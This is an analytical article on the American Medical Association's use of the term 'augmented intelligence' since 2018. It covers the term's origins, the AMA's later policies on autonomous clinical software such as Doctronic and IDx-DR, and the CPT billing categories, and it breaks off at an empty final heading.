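# The American Medical Association's term "augmented intelligence" and the debate over it

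## What the AMA decided in 2018 and the reasons it gave

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest organisation of physicians in the United States. Since June 2018 it has used the term "augmented intelligence", still abbreviated "AI", for health care software that most people, including US regulators, call artificial intelligence. Examples are programs that look for tumours on scans or predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The AMA chose "augmented" to stress that such software should enhance human intelligence and not replace it.

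The choice of word matters because the AMA lobbies Congress and federal agencies and owns the code set that American doctors use to bill for their work. The term also conflates three separate questions: what a program does, what it should do, and who should be in charge of it. Even if a program can make a diagnosis with no doctor present, a clinic still has to decide whether to let it and who should be responsible for a mistake.

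### How the House of Delegates adopted the term

The AMA makes policy by vote in its House of Delegates, where every state medical association and every major national specialty society has proportional representation. The delegates meet twice a year to debate proposals from their own delegations, the AMA's councils or its Board of Trustees, according to the AMA's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), a letter to the US National Science Foundation. A small panel of delegates, called a reference committee, first hears testimony on each proposal and advises the House how to vote.

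The House votes only on the recommendations at the end of a board report. If the delegates adopt them, they become policy. The delegates "file" the rest of the report, which puts it on record without making it policy. The AMA records the policies that come out of House votes in its PolicyFinder database, according to its *Reports of Reference Committees* (2018).

Until 2018 the AMA had no policy on AI. Healthcare IT News (2018) remarked on the gap a week before the annual meeting because the AMA has strong opinions on most subjects. According to the meeting's proceedings (American Medical Association, 2018), two of the AMA's councils had also pointed out the gap, and the board concluded that it put the AMA "at a strategic disadvantage" in the public debate. One of them, the Council on Legislation, had spent 18 months meeting physicians who develop AI or bring it into clinics.

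The House met in Chicago from June 9 to 13, according to the schedule in *Speakers' Letter* (Bailey and Scott, 2018). Two proposals on AI came before it, both already with the new term in their titles: Board of Trustees Report 41, "Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care", and Resolution 205, "Augmented Intelligence", from the American Academy of Pediatrics. The Academy wanted AMA policy on AI to reflect the principle that every patient should have access, day and night, to a primary care physician who can see the patient's records. It also wanted funding for AI to enhance the "medical home", a primary care practice that coordinates all of a patient's care, so that AI would reach the patients who need it without becoming compulsory for everyone.

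Reference Committee B told the House it had heard mixed testimony on the resolution and overwhelming support for the board's report (in the collection that opens with the American Medical Association's *Reference Committee on Amendments to Constitution and Bylaws (A-18)*, 2018). It advised the delegates to adopt the board's recommendations in place of the resolution, with one amendment. The board had promised to safeguard "individuals'" privacy, and the committee changed this to "patients' and other individuals'" after hearing that patients should be the focus. The House agreed, and sent the pediatricians' request about funding back for further study. None of the testimony the committee summarised concerned the name "augmented intelligence".

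In the policy, number H-480.940, the AMA undertakes to do five things:

- help set priorities for health care AI;
- bring practising physicians into its design and testing;
- promote tools that are clinically validated, transparent and reproducible, and whose developers attend to bias and privacy;
- encourage education about what AI can and cannot do;
- explore legal questions such as liability, and press for proper oversight.

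The policy's opening sentence uses the phrase "augmented intelligence (AI)" without defining it, and no clause forbids software to replace a physician. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a board member, was firmer in the AMA's press release, *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, where he spoke of "an irreplaceable human clinician". The board had explained its choice of term in the part of the report that the delegates only filed, so they made the term official without voting on the reasons for it.

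A year later, the board wrote in the American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2019) that AMA physician leaders had considered the term "artificial intelligence" and decided against it through the House of Delegates process. The record of June 2018 contains little sign that the House debated the two terms. The councils probably made the choice earlier, since the Council on Long Range Planning and Development had sent the board a memorandum entitled *A Primer on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence* in February 2018.

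### Engelbart, IBM and the source of the phrase

The idea of machines that augment people is much older than the AMA's interest in it. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose laboratory later built the first computer mouse, described it in 1962 in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems, and he treated the person, the tools and the training as a single system. In Report 41, the AMA's board drew its support for the idea from a company, and none of the report's 36 references is to Engelbart.

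When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for comments on AI in 2016, IBM replied that it was "guided by the term 'augmented intelligence'" rather than "artificial intelligence". IBM distinguished systems that enhance and scale human expertise from systems that try to replicate all of human intelligence. The American Medical Association's board quoted this reply in its report to support its own usage, and named IBM in the text. A version of the report that the AMA printed in July 2018 and enclosed with its letter to the National Science Foundation attributes the same words to "a technology company", but the accompanying note, reference 3, still cites IBM Research's 2016 submission.

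IBM was selling its Watson software to hospitals at the time. Experts from IBM Watson, along with others from a diagnostic project called Human Dx, had met all seven AMA councils at the AMA's interim meeting in 2017. A company that hopes to sell software to doctors has good reason to present it as help rather than competition, so IBM's preference for the term is weak evidence about what the software does, though this doesn't make the term wrong.

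The support had not widened much by 2019. That year the board wrote that "augmented" had become the preferred term among "key technology companies", but it cited only a 2016 news article about IBM and a 2017 post on an IBM blog.

### Software, or a way of using software

The board described artificial intelligence as a collection of computational methods for building systems that do tasks which normally require human intelligence. It preferred "augmented intelligence" in health care mainly because the term reflects "the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision making" when clinicians work with those methods. *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*, an article in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, gave only this reason.

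The trouble is that the definition of artificial intelligence describes software, while the definition of augmented intelligence describes a person with software available. The second definition is therefore about an arrangement, and the same program can be part of many arrangements without any change to its code. A hospital can show the program's estimate to a doctor, who weighs it against everything else she knows about the patient, or it can let the estimate trigger a phone call or a change in the queue before any doctor looks.

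The American Medical Association's own examples include a system that informed clinicians' decisions but also automated one step. At the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, one program used insurance claims to predict a patient's risk of readmission before the patient arrived. A second used laboratory and clinical data to revise the prediction every 15 minutes during the stay. Clinicians consulted the result when they decided whom to discharge, which is augmentation in the board's sense. Before they consulted it, however, rules derived from further machine learning determined which program took precedence when the two disagreed.

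Another example was Cardiogram, an application that looks for high blood pressure and sleep apnea in Apple Watch heart-rate readings. In a study of more than 6,000 patients with the University of California, San Francisco, it detected high blood pressure with 82 percent accuracy and sleep apnea with 90 percent. Because the patient wears the watch, its readings can enhance a clinician's decision only if a clinician sees them.

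But people often name things after their purpose, and a hearing aid in a drawer is still a hearing aid. "Augmented intelligence" can fairly be read the same way, as a name for software that people build to help clinicians, however others later use it. The AMA itself moved towards this view. In *Health care AI holds promise, but physicians' perspective needed*, a news story for the AMA, O'Reilly wrote that the term is better because these methods "should enhance" the decisions of patients and physicians. In 2019 the AMA's board wrote that the term "more accurately reflects the purpose" of such systems, including fully autonomous ones, and that new terms should state the expectation that technology will complement human work.

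A policy can reasonably include purposes and expectations, but these concern what software ought to do, and the board had begun by offering "augmented intelligence" as the more accurate description of what software does. If a developer builds a program to work without a clinician, the AMA can object to it, but calling it "augmented intelligence" doesn't show that it works differently.

### Narrow AI and the forecast behind the term

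The board also argued that health care AI tools were narrow, would remain so for the foreseeable future, and were therefore "better characterized as narrow AI that augments human intelligence". It took the terms "narrow" and "general" AI from the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in December 2017 that never passed. The bill defined general AI as methods that produce systems whose intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a human's across the range of cognitive, emotional and social behaviours. It defined narrow AI as methods for specific applications, such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition.

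That conclusion does not follow, because a system can be narrow and still take over the one task it performs, as a self-driving taxi would take over its driver's. The American Medical Association's board even quoted a passage that points to this possibility. In 2016 the American College of Radiology had told the White House that AI could augment radiologists and might also partly relieve shortages of medical experts. Where there is no expert, the software has no expertise to augment unless it is helping a less specialised clinician.

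The board relied for its view of the future on a February 2018 hearing before a House of Representatives subcommittee. It reported that three national experts had testified that general AI was decades away and had "agreed" that AI is best characterised as augmented intelligence. The transcript, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018), supports the claim about timing better than the claim that the experts agreed on the term.

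Representative Thomas Massie asked the four witnesses, in what he called a "speed round", how long it would be before a machine passed the Turing test, which requires that a person conversing with a computer be unable to tell that it is not human. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel said twenty years or more. Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech joked that it would happen the day after his death. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, expected a machine to pass much sooner, because the test mostly measures human gullibility, but he put true human-level intelligence at least 20 to 25 years off. Ian Buck of the chip maker NVIDIA compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and, when Massie pressed him, said "decades". Three of the four witnesses did say decades, but they were giving quick answers to a question about the Turing test.

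Only Etzioni used the phrase "augmented intelligence" aloud, and he did so tentatively, while describing how people should behave. He said AI would serve people well if they did not rubber-stamp its decisions and realised that "maybe" it should be thought of as augmented intelligence. Isbell, who also expected no general AI soon, told the subcommittee that people might before long trust an x-ray machine to find a tumour as much as they trust the doctor, and that AI would increasingly replace drivers and cashiers. Unless the other witnesses endorsed the term in their written statements, the board overstated their agreement. The AMA left the clause about the term out of the July version and kept the one about decades.

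The forecast also looks mistaken now. Etzioni told the same subcommittee hearing in 2018 that a system able to work across many tasks, without people retraining it by hand for each one, would be a major breakthrough and was very far off. By late 2026, a single model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could translate, interpret images, write software and answer medical questions with no retraining in between. Such a model is clearly not narrow as the bill defines the term. It is much more doubtful that it matches a human across the whole cognitive, emotional and social range, so it falls in a gap between the bill's two definitions.

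Forecasters disagree about how long the gap will last. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which its members gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. It had asked when AI would outperform strong professionals, those at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of prediction, said 2047. The milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. Still, the 2018 witnesses' predictions would be about right or even too early if the longer forecast holds, and at least ten years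 too late if the shorter one does.

On October 26, 2018, the AMA's chief executive, James Madara, wrote to the National Science Foundation about the federal plan for AI research. He said that AI is more appropriately characterised as augmented intelligence because general AI applications "do not, yet, exist". With the word "yet", he partly acknowledged that this reason for the name would no longer hold if such applications were developed, and nobody knows when that might happen. The AMA could still hold that physicians should direct the care of patients, because that position does not depend on how capable the software is, but it would have to defend the word "augmented" on the same ground.

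In the same letter, Madara asked federal agencies to work with outside groups to develop a common nomenclature for AI and update it regularly. He wrote that the fragmented use of terms in digital medicine had caused difficulties over regulation, payment and insurance coverage. As an example, he distinguished deep learning systems, which learn from data through many-layered networks, from language or image recognition systems that don't use deep learning. Regulators might need to oversee the two differently, he wrote, and their costs might differ. The term "augmented intelligence" doesn't make that distinction, since the AMA applies it to both. Madara's letter spells out AI as "artificial intelligence" at the start, while the report enclosed with it uses the abbreviation for "augmented intelligence".

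## How AMA policy and public statements have used the term since 2018

In June 2019 the House of Delegates adopted a second policy titled "Augmented Intelligence in Health Care" (H-480.939). The AMA announced it under the headline "Put augmented intelligence in practice of medicine". The delegates had mostly listed things the AMA would encourage and explore in 2018, but this time they took positions on who should pay for AI, how governments should regulate it and who should be liable when it fails.

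The delegates also added a final, tenth clause, with no counterpart in the 2018 policy, describing AI as a technology designed to strengthen human thinking and the patient-physician relationship rather than replace either. In another clause, the AMA calls for companies that make "autonomous AI systems with clinical applications", meaning screening, diagnosis or treatment, to accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance against it. Although these systems leave out the physician, the delegates, like the board that year, classed them as augmented intelligence.

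The AMA appends its existing policies, including H-480.939, to new proposals such as *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). Much of H-480.939 protects physicians' independence and income. Under the policy, insurers should pay for clinical AI only if good evidence supports it. No hospital, insurer or government should make the use of AI a condition of a licence or of payment, and anyone who imposes a system should be liable if physicians then cannot avoid its risks. The AMA also opposes payment for systems sold under "gag clauses", which stop users from disclosing flaws or harm to patients. A legislator could write these demands into a bill without using the word "augmented".

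By 2023 the AMA's delegates were using "augmented intelligence" in some policies simply as a name for AI, even when the software didn't assist a treating physician. In a policy on insurers' "use of augmented intelligence for review of patient claims", they asked for a human to examine the patient's records before any denial. A program that recommends refusing a scan may assist the insurer's staff, but it doesn't assist the physician who ordered the scan. In another policy, on chatbots and misinformation, the delegates asked journals not to accept "augmented intelligence systems" as authors.

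The AMA reprinted both policies with *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), a resolution from the Texas delegation. The delegation asked the House to declare that augmented intelligence "should be the preferred health care term over artificial intelligence", because the software should provide "information for consideration". In the next sentence, however, it described augmented intelligence as "assistive or fully autonomous", and fully autonomous software acts without anyone first considering its information. The delegation also used the ordinary term itself when it asked for payment to physicians who use "artificial intelligence tools".

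In June 2024, the delegates debated this proposal, a resolution on insurers and a long report from the board. They failed to agree and postponed their decisions until November, according to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*. Delegates also raised questions more basic than the choice of name, including what counts as an AI-powered service. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician in Los Angeles, asked how many people in the room could tell when their electronic health records used algorithms.

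In November 2024 the House adopted policy H-480.931, based on principles that the AMA had refined with specialty societies and outside experts. The policy does not include the Texas clause on the preferred term, but it does turn the idea behind the term into a procedure. Wherever AI influences a clinical decision, there must be specified points at which a "qualified human" can intervene, defined as a licensed physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. The physician should intervene earlier when the possible harm is greater.

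A hospital can check whether it follows that rule much more easily than it can check whether its software is "augmented". The rule is also strict, since a family doctor who relies on software to read eye scans she isn't trained to read alone would not count as qualified to oversee that software. The delegates left some room for such cases by writing that "with few exceptions" there "generally should be" a qualified human in the loop.

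### What the AMA tells the public and lawmakers

The AMA's web page *Augmented intelligence in medicine* defines the term as "a conceptualization of artificial intelligence that focuses on AI's assistive role". This is more careful than the board's 2018 account, because the AMA concedes that it means the same technology as everyone else and is choosing what to emphasise. But the sentence ends with another claim about the technology, that AI's "design enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it". The AMA attributes the usage to the House of Delegates, which has written the term into one policy after another but seems never to have adopted the clause that Texas proposed.

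Ehrenfeld had made a bolder, testable claim about results in the AMA's 2018 press release on the first policy. He said that AI combined with a clinician can deliver care in a way that "outperforms what either can do alone".

In most of its publications, the AMA spells out the term once and then uses "AI", which readers can take to mean either augmented or artificial intelligence. The AMA news story *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) uses the phrase "augmented intelligence (AI)—often called artificial intelligence". In November 2025, the AMA announced a policy to expand training in "Augmented Intelligence (AI)" for medical students and practising doctors.

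The AMA's surveys partly support the view that AI assists physicians. More than 80 percent of physicians reported using AI in their work in 2026, double the rate in 2023. More than three-quarters said it improved their ability to care for patients, up from 65 percent, and about 40 percent felt both excited and concerned. These doctors mostly use AI as a tool themselves, but a survey of physicians will miss software that works without a physician.

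In November 2025, the AMA asked the US Senate's health committee for physicians to be full partners in AI from design to clinical use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*. It also asked the federal government to coordinate its rules, warning that fragmented or duplicative regulation could hinder adoption. The AMA further recommended that physicians actively review and validate what AI produces, Lagasse (2025) reported in *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI*. The AMA's brief for state lobbying concentrates on transparency, physicians' liability and insurers' use of AI. The AMA has separately urged risk-based federal oversight of generative AI, which produces text or images.

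In these policies and statements, the AMA assumed that AI would spread through medicine and mostly tried to influence the conditions of its use. If a state let software treat patients without a doctor, the AMA would have to decide whether to seek regulation or a ban.

### Doctronic and the proposals of spring 2026

That problem arose in Utah, where a company called Doctronic gained authority for its AI to renew prescriptions independently under a pilot project with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The dispute over the pilot is about whether a renewal is just paperwork. If it is, automating it resembles the administrative software that the AMA welcomes. But a renewal also gives a doctor a chance to notice that a dose no longer suits the patient. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, said in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI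 Creep in Medicine* (2026), a MedPage Today report, that refills for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression "are not merely administrative transactions".

In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch, a physician member of the AMA, cited Doctronic in a resolution to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice, which can send proposals on to the House. She also cited the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress to explore letting AI prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration had approved it, and a model law for an autonomous AI "provider" from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas. Her resolution opens with the benefits of AI, including help for primary care doctors in rural areas.

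She asked the AMA to draft two model laws of its own. One would declare that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The other would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of the boards that license doctors, from enabling independent licences for AI. The federation was an odd target because the state boards, not the federation, grant licences.

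Matthew Gold, another physician, made a more modest proposal in the AMA's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (April 2026). He wanted doctors in each hospital to meet regularly, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of every patient whose care had involved an AI recommendation. These reviews would test whether oversight was working, whereas requiring a physician to approve each decision would not do so on its own. But in a busy hospital where AI is used in most patients' care, reviewing every case might take more time than the software saves.

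### What the House adopted in June 2026

The policy on autonomous AI that the House adopted on June 9 originated with the Texas Medical Association. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the association had just adopted its own policy against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care. It asked its delegates to seek a similar policy from the AMA.

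The AMA's version is milder. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, Henry (2026) reported for the AMA that its leaders must lobby for laws under which autonomous and semi-autonomous tools work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". Such tools must also preserve continuity of care, provide auditable safety and efficacy data, and follow rules on liability and documentation. The actions Henry described include neither of Tyroch's model laws, and the delegates ordered only a study on licensure.

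The new clause's effect depends largely on how "direction" is read. A physician who checks each renewal before it goes out is directing the software, but arguably so is one who switches it on for two hundred stable patients and reads a monthly report. The 2024 policy favours the stricter reading, and the delegates required tools to follow existing AMA policy, but a legislature could easily copy the new clause without the old one.

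In the debate before the vote, Avani Patel of Mississippi repeated another delegate's account of a program that had misread a laboratory report. The program mistook a patient's haemoglobin level, 11.2, for a measure of long-term blood sugar and diagnosed diabetes. A physician looking at the same page would probably catch the mistake, but a single second-hand account can't establish how often programs or doctors make such errors.

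Leif Knight, a delegate for doctors in training, opposed independent AI prescribers with an argument that would still apply if the software improved. Knight conceded that AI "may one day be more efficient than us" but wanted to preserve "the humanity of being someone's doctor". Knight also feared that poor communities would get algorithms while others got physicians. That is a serious worry, but its strength depends on what other care is available. A cheap program may well displace doctors where patients can choose between the two, but forbidding it could leave patients with nothing if they already wait months for any appointment.

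Seliby Perkins wanted more study before the House adopted anything. Her academy supports AI "where physicians can verify the output", a condition that can be difficult to meet. The AMA's science council had proposed that clinical tools present their evidence clearly enough for physicians to verify and validate the recommendations. According to the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee E* (2026), delegates objected that AI tools cannot always provide explanations for their output. The House settled for "sufficient information to make sound clinical decisions". If a physician cannot tell why a program recommends a drug, her approval protects the patient only as much as her independent judgment of the case does.

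The delegates were firmer with insurers. The AMA now opposes letting autonomous and semi-autonomous AI replace physician review in insurers' coverage decisions. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, sources and version history of any tool used in a denial, and it wants these tools audited at least once a year and after every significant change. The 2024 policy already called for a physician of the right specialty to review each AI recommendation to deny care, so the main additions were the audits and the detailed disclosures.

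Texas law provided a precedent. Senate Bill 815, enacted in 2025, bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", meaning a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. Physicians have a financial interest both in fewer denials and in keeping prescribing to themselves. Patients more obviously share the interest in fewer denials.

In its press release on the June policies, the AMA summed up the principle as AI serving as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". That description fits the rule for insurers better than the one for clinical software, because the delegates had just set conditions under which autonomous clinical tools could operate.

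### From studying licensure to ruling it out

In August the AMA published a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). In October, between meetings of the House, it issued another on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The AMA held that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence, and it offered four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensure, according to *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026). *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (Gleeson, 2026) also covered the release.

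In November, five months after its delegates had asked for a study of the subject, the AMA announced new policy under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. No evidence could change this position, whereas the idea that AI can earn authority through evidence implies that a program with good enough evidence should eventually get some.

The two positions are compatible if clinical authority does not require a physician's licence. Nurse practitioners prescribe drugs without one, and regulators approve medical devices on evidence without classifying them as doctors. But Doctronic's software got its authority from a pilot project rather than a physician's licence, so a rule about those licences would not by itself stop Utah or any other state from doing the same again. The June demand that a treating physician direct the software applies much more directly to the pilot.

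### Two names for the same software

As the AMA moved from recommending a word to demanding legal limits, its members and staff used the word less consistently.

| 2026 | Text | Status | Name for the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Tyroch's resolution on prescribing and licensure | Proposed | "artificial intelligence" in the title and both demands |
| April | Gold's resolution on hospital reviews | Proposed | "augmented" in the title, "augmented/artificial" in the demand |
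| June | Policy on autonomous clinical tools | Adopted | "augmented and/or artificial intelligence" |
| June | Ophthalmologists' resolution on care teams | Adopted | "artificial intelligence" |
| June | AMA press release | Announcement | "AI" throughout |
| November | AMA press release | Announcement | "artificial intelligence" |

The resolution on care teams, which the AMA (2026) listed among the specialty societies' proposals, is the most surprising of these. The American Academy of Ophthalmology wanted the AMA to teach physicians about tools that improve communication and support decisions in teams led by doctors. The academy called these tools artificial intelligence, even though they fit the board's 2018 description of augmentation.

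According to the text that MedPage Today quoted, the delegates ordered a study of "autonomous and semiautonomous augmented and/or artificial intelligence performing clinical functions". The AMA's own definition stresses an assistive role, so autonomous augmented intelligence is close to a contradiction. In the AMA's news story, Henry quoted the same passage with "AI" instead of "augmented and/or artificial intelligence". The abbreviation makes the problem less obvious, but readers tend to take it to mean "artificial intelligence". Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), which reworked the June press release, changed the "AI" in the release's opening sentence to "artificial intelligence".

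The AMA does not appear to have explained the mixed usage. Part of the reason may be that each delegation drafts its own resolutions, and House members may not want to argue over a name when they agree on the substance. But this cannot explain the November press release, which came from the AMA itself.

A better explanation is that the AMA's preferred term does not suit its new demands. If augmented intelligence by definition assists a physician, nobody would propose to license it as one. To argue against software that replaces doctors, the AMA needs a term that covers such software. In 2019 it had urged people to put augmented intelligence in the practice of medicine. In November 2026 it said it was drawing a clear line between artificial intelligence as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine, under the headline "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor".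 The headline uses "augment" as a verb, and "can" leaves open that some artificial intelligence does something else.

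## Autonomous software and other objections to the term

Two months before the House of Delegates adopted "augmented intelligence", the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let a company market a program that makes a diagnosis without a specialist. The program, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The FDA (2018) called the technology artificial intelligence in its April 11, 2018 announcement. The maker has since renamed the program LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

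Doctors treat retinopathy best when they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. The company wanted to test them at the primary care office, where they go anyway.

### How IDx-DR screens a patient

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how a clinic uses the system. A staff member, who needs four hours of training but no experience with eyes, takes two pictures of each retina. One centres on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The operator sends the four pictures to the company's server, where one algorithm checks within seconds whether they are clear enough. If they aren't, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and has up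 to three more.

A second algorithm then searches the pictures for the signs an eye doctor would look for, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines its findings into a single result for the clinic, either positive, with advice to refer the patient to an eye care professional, or negative, with advice to test again in 12 months.

An eye specialist is involved only after a positive result, or when the software can't produce a result. The patient's own doctor has a larger role. According to the FDA's authorisation summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the device is for sale only to physicians or on their order, and physicians "should review IDx-DR results" and advise patients about referral. But the doctor reviews the software's conclusion, and may have no training in reading the photographs it is based on.

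The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Expert photographers took a second, more detailed set of images of each patient, and three readers at a specialist centre graded them without seeing the software's results. Among the 819 patients the researchers could fully analyse, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. It caught all 16 cases of the most advanced form. In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients directly had found 33 to 73 percent of cases by the same standard, though in different patients. The company paid for the trial and its founder led it, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results.

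How far the software determines a patient's care depends on the result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) describes it as a way to find patients who need a specialist rather than a source of final diagnoses, and the FDA requires a warning that it gives "a screening diagnosis only". A positive result fits that description because a specialist examines the patient next, but after a negative result the patient may not be examined again for a year. In the trial, 581 patients got a negative result, and 25 of those results were wrong. A few more patients had signs of possible glaucoma, which an eye doctor might have noticed but IDx-DR doesn't check for.

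### One name for assistive and autonomous systems

In a 2019 report that described the autonomous system IDx-DR, the American Medical Association's board defended the term "augmented intelligence". It wrote that the term suits health care systems "whether assistive or fully autonomous", because they are all "intended to coexist with human decision-making".

A program can coexist with doctors' decisions without helping doctors make them. For example, it could take over every diabetic eye exam in a clinic while the doctors went on treating everything else. If the term covers both this kind of program and the kind that assists doctors, a patient who hears that "augmented intelligence" has checked her eyes cannot tell whether any doctor looked at them.

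The board's own examples differ in whether a specialist examines the image. Viz.AI Contact, which the FDA also authorised in 2018, searches brain scans for a blocked artery and texts a stroke specialist, who still examines the scan. The specialist learns of the case sooner and makes the decision, which is what most people would understand by augmentation. With IDx-DR, the eye program, no specialist examines the picture. The board also quoted an expert who preferred the word "dyadarity", for a partnership of human and machine in which "ultimately the human will be responsible for making the decision", a description that fits Viz.AI Contact much better than IDx-DR.

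The board also needed the distinction between assistive and autonomous software, which its term leaves out. It wrote that anyone deciding whether to pay for a system must first establish whether it is assistive or fully autonomous. The AMA's demand that makers of autonomous systems accept liability for misdiagnosis depends on the same distinction. Michael Abràmoff, the eye doctor who founded IDx, agreed with that demand at an AMA meeting. He argued that if a company says its software "does what a specialist does", the company has to assume liability, as a doctor would.

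*Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*, written by Robeznieks for the AMA, reports Abràmoff's remarks alongside a defence of the term by Jesse Ehrenfeld, then chair of the AMA's board. Ehrenfeld said that in health care "machines are not acting alone but rather in concert" with physicians. The article also praises IDx-DR for making an autonomous diagnosis that needs no specialist review. Both statements can be true if Ehrenfeld meant the patient's care as a whole, since one physician orders the test and another treats the disease.

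The AMA's best reply is that "augmented intelligence" describes a purpose for the whole system of care. Its board made a version of this argument in 2019, saying that these systems, whether assistive or autonomous, "should augment and scale the capabilities" of physicians, the wider care team and patients. IDx-DR serves that purpose rather well, since it lets a family practice offer a test for diabetic retinopathy that it couldn't offer before and leaves eye specialists more time for people who have the disease.

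But this reply would let almost any replacement count as augmentation at the scale of a whole health system. A hospital that let software read all its scans and closed its radiology department could say that it had augmented the care team's capabilities. The AMA would surely object, but it could not base its objection on the definition.

### The AMA's billing codes draw the distinction

The AMA's billing codes are called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). In September 2021 the CPT Editorial Panel accepted Appendix S, which sorts AI services into three categories, and in May 2026 it revised the definitions. The panel classifies software by its output and the role of that output in care. The definitions here follow the current version of the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, and the examples come from the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025).

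| Category | What the software produces | What the physician does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no new measure and no conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report | Assessing the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a score or index, with no independent conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient | Estimating how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow |
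| Autonomous | An interpretation, with a diagnosis or a recommended action, or the action itself | Accepts, stops or supervises, depending on the level | Retinal imaging |

The panel further divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject it. At Level II it gives people a reasonable opportunity to stop it, then acts on its recommendation if no one does. At Level III it starts treatment itself and continues until a physician intervenes.

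The retinal imaging in the table has the code 92229. The AMA doesn't name IDx-DR there, but the software fits the definition because it interprets the photographs with no physician involved at the time. The AMA doesn't assign it a level either, but Level I seems right because a referral happens only if someone at the clinic makes it. But the physician's power to "implement or reject" means more after a positive result, because a negative result leaves nothing to implement for a year.

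Under the AMA's policy, IDx-DR is augmented intelligence, but under its billing codes the software is autonomous, not augmentative. The AMA has used the two vocabularies side by side. Robeznieks's *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices* presents "assistive", "augmentative" and "autonomous" as terms for services that doctors deliver "via augmented intelligence (AI), often called artificial intelligence". Readers have to work out that augmented intelligence is not always augmentative.

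The mismatch probably arose because the House of Delegates chose a name to express a position, while the CPT panel needed categories that doctors and insurers could apply to a bill. The panel did not define "AI", reasoning that the use of any service can be described without the term. An earlier web version of the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* referred to "artificial intelligence/augmented intelligence (AI)" applications, but the current one has only "artificial intelligence (AI)".

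In January 2026 Bruce Quinn, who writes on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, complained that the AMA offered Appendix S as guidance without saying what the guidance was for. The revised text states that it is meant to help applicants choose the wording of new codes. The panel also replaced "machine" with "software output(s)" and tried to clarify the distinction between "assistive" and "augmentative", which applicants had found hard to draw. By then it had accepted 43 codes classified in this way, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The AMA wrote there that precise terms help physicians understand how much oversight an algorithm needs, though the term "augmented intelligence" does not indicate this.

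Richard Frank, who helped lead the work on the appendix, said in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". This is literally true at Level I, but at Level III the physician supervises treatment that the software has already begun, which is a much looser kind of control.

### Is "augmented" a euphemism?

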